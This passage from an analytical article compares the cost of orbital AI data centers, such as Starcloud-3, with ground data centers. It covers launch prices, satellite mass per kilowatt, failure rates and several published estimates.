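SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while its customers also pay its profit margin. If a Starship flight cost SpaceX $200 per kilogram and it charged customers $500, Starcloud would pay $900,000 more than SpaceX to launch a 3-ton satellite. For a 200-kilowatt satellite, that is $4,500 per kilowatt, almost as much as Johnston's estimate for all the satellite's hardware except the chips.

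SpaceX also decides who flies first. It has launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which both compete with Starlink, so it doesn't automatically turn rivals away. But those launches used Falcon 9, which was flying often. While Starship flights are scarce, selling one to Starcloud could delay Starmind.

### Comparing orbit with the ground

A data center needs chips wherever it is, so Turyshev leaves them out and compares the cost of everything around them. By this test, orbit can compete if:

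(launch price + construction price) × mass per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ infrastructure cost on Earth

Turyshev puts the cost of a ground data center's building, power equipment and cooling at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that, a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch, even before communications and operations. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times as much per kilogram.

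Reducing the weight per kilowatt helps as much as reducing the launch price. At Starcloud-3's planned 15 kg per kilowatt, the price limit rises to between $670 and $2,700 per kilogram. A launch at $500 per kilogram would be under that limit, but one at Falcon 9's price still would not.

This test covers only the initial cost. The full comparison also has to include the electricity the satellite saves and how long it lasts.

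### A worked example: Starcloud-3

Starcloud-3 is planned to weigh 3 metric tons, supply 200 kilowatts and last about five years. The table compares its cost at Falcon 9's price per kilogram and at Johnston's target price with the same amount of computing on Earth. (The satellite itself is meant for Starship.)

| Cost over five years, in millions of dollars | Orbit, launch at $3,400/kg | Orbit, launch at $500/kg | Earth |
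|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Satellite or building, without chips | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total without chips | 11.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 72 GPUs | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Total | 13.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Johnston estimates that the satellite costs $5 million per megawatt and the building on Earth costs $12 million to $15 million per megawatt. The midpoint, $13.5 million, is used here for the building. The building is assumed to last 15 years, so a third of its cost falls within the five-year period. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 20% added for cooling and other losses. The GPUs cost $30,000 each, as in the earlier estimate for Starcloud, although new ones may cost more.

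Spread over five years, the launch costs $2 million a year at the higher price and $300,000 a year at the lower one. The electricity saved is worth about $170,000 a year, so even at the lower price the launch costs nearly twice as much as it saves.

Including the chips adds the same amount to each column, so the gap in dollars stays the same but the ratio falls. At the higher launch price, orbit costs 6.4 times as much as Earth excluding the chips and 3.4 times as much including them.

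Electricity makes up about a fifth of the total cost of a data center on Earth, and would make up about a tenth if the GPUs cost three times as much. The consulting firm Bain expects lower running costs to be one of orbit's largest advantages, because electricity takes up most of a ground data center's annual operating budget. But that budget doesn't include buying the chips, so free power would save a much smaller share of the total cost.

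On these assumptions, computing in orbit would cost the same as on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. If power on the ground cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, orbit would break even at $500 per kilogram. A developer who can't get a grid connection might pay that much for power.

However, the example favors Starcloud because it leaves out interest on money spent before launch, communications costs and failures. Forethought estimates that an orbital data center needs about 38% more non-computing hardware over five years because nobody can replace its failed chips. Adding 38% to the launch and satellite costs reduces the break-even launch price from $250 to just under $90.

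Whole satellites can fail too. Turyshev multiplies the cost of each unit of computing by:

*λT* ÷ (1 − *e*^(−*λT*))

Here *λ* is the yearly failure rate and *T* is the planned life in years. With a failure rate of 10% a year and a five-year life, computing costs 27% more than if no satellites failed. At 20% a year, it costs 58% more. If satellites fail at 10% a year and chips on the ground become 20% more efficient each year, Turyshev puts the increase at 93%. The 93% figure overstates orbit's disadvantage because chips already installed on Earth become outdated too, although their owner can replace them in the same building.

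### Published estimates

Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, a study for the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, expect computing in orbit to match computing on Earth on cost in the late 2030s and think it could become viable sooner. According to Huxiu's *研究称太空数据中心基础设施成本是地面17倍 经济性存疑* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, the infrastructure for one GPU now costs $6.29 an hour in orbit, 17.5 times the $0.36 it costs on Earth. The total cost of computing is only 4.4 times as high in orbit, because the same chips are needed in both places.

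The study's example is a 30.5-kilowatt orbital unit whose infrastructure costs $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch. The remaining $1.5 million is about $49,000 per kilowatt, roughly ten times Johnston's estimate for Starcloud. If the study is right, the satellite hardware would cost more than ground infrastructure even if the launch were free.

Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* estimates a smaller gap, with costs before computing hardware of about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on Earth. Launch accounts for most of the difference. The paper argues that orbit is becoming more competitive because Nvidia's guidance for its next large systems points toward $100 per watt. But that figure appears to include the computers, which an orbital data center would also need.

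*The $200/kg Threshold* assumes a much lower launch price of $200/kg. It puts launch at $8.28 million per megawatt and the spacecraft at $8 million, for a total of $16.28 million, compared with $10 million to $14 million for a ground data center. Neither figure includes chips. The launch figure implies a weight of about 41 kg per kilowatt. At Starcloud-3's planned weight per kilowatt, launch would cost $3 million and the total would be $11 million, within the range for a ground data center. Much of the disagreement about cost is therefore about whether anyone can build a satellite that light.

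Forethought is more optimistic and expects orbital data centers to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on track. It calculates that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, and that at about $50 it would be cheaper than any source on the ground. Off-grid power is easier to match on cost than ordinary grid power because the developer has to pay for its own generators or batteries. Forethought also starts from a launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram, less than half of Turyshev's figure.

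Bain estimates that launch costs per unit of computing could fall by as much as 80% by 2035. In the SemiAnalysis example, a drop of that size would save about $1.3 million, but the infrastructure would still cost $60,000 per kilowatt. Bain also expects solar arrays and radiators to become cheaper as production grows, and its case that costs in orbit could approach those on Earth depends on those savings too.

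### The skeptics' case

Musk's forecast is far more ambitious than any of these estimates. In an interview quoted by Nishball and colleagues, he predicted that within about five years SpaceX would be launching "a few hundred gigawatts per year" of AI computing. At Starcloud-3's planned weight per kilowatt, 300 gigawatts of satellites would weigh 4.5 million metric tons. With 150 tons on each Starship, that would take 30,000 flights a year, or about 82 a day.

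SoftBank's Masayoshi Son objects mainly to the timing. Huxiu reports that he thinks orbital data centers make little sense because computing on Earth will mainly decide the AI race. Son has a financial interest in this view because SoftBank has invested heavily in data centers on the ground. But even Forethought doesn't expect orbit to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. If the race is over by then, cheap launches in the 2030s will come too late to affect it, though orbital data centers could still become a good business if demand keeps growing.

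Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said in November 2026 that computing in orbit might cost up to 100 times as much as on the ground, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. Corio wanted to explore the options on Earth first. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* notes that the remarks came weeks after Google launched its own test satellite. Corio's figure is much higher than SemiAnalysis's and seems to have no published breakdown, so it is weak evidence about what a mass-produced satellite would cost. A ratio of 100 is not extreme for a prototype, since Starcloud-1 cost far more than 100 times as much per watt as a ground data center.

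BCG (2026), another consulting firm, considers launch technology close to ready and cooling and maintenance in orbit the main obstacles. But new customers can't always book a rocket that is technically ready. Falcon 9, for example, is closed to new orders.

According to Huxiu, AI servers become outdated in three to five years, while many spacecraft are designed to last 10 to 20. Starcloud avoids this mismatch by planning for five-year satellites, but it would have to pay for a new satellite and another launch each time it replaced the hardware.

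### Small processors on satellites that fly anyway

Edge processors mostly avoid this cost comparison because they fly on satellites whose other work pays for the launch. This also supports Turyshev's view that satellites like Planet's and Kepler's are the best place to start.

The four Jetson Orins on a Kepler satellite draw at most 240 watts, so at 40 kg per kilowatt they would add about 10 kg. Launching that mass would cost roughly $62,000 at SpaceX's 2025 rideshare price. On Earth, the same modules would use about $840 worth of electricity in five years. The electricity savings would cover only a small fraction of the launch cost, but customers are paying for faster answers and less data to send to the ground.

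A launch shortage could delay Kepler's next group of satellites, even though the computers add little to the launch cost.
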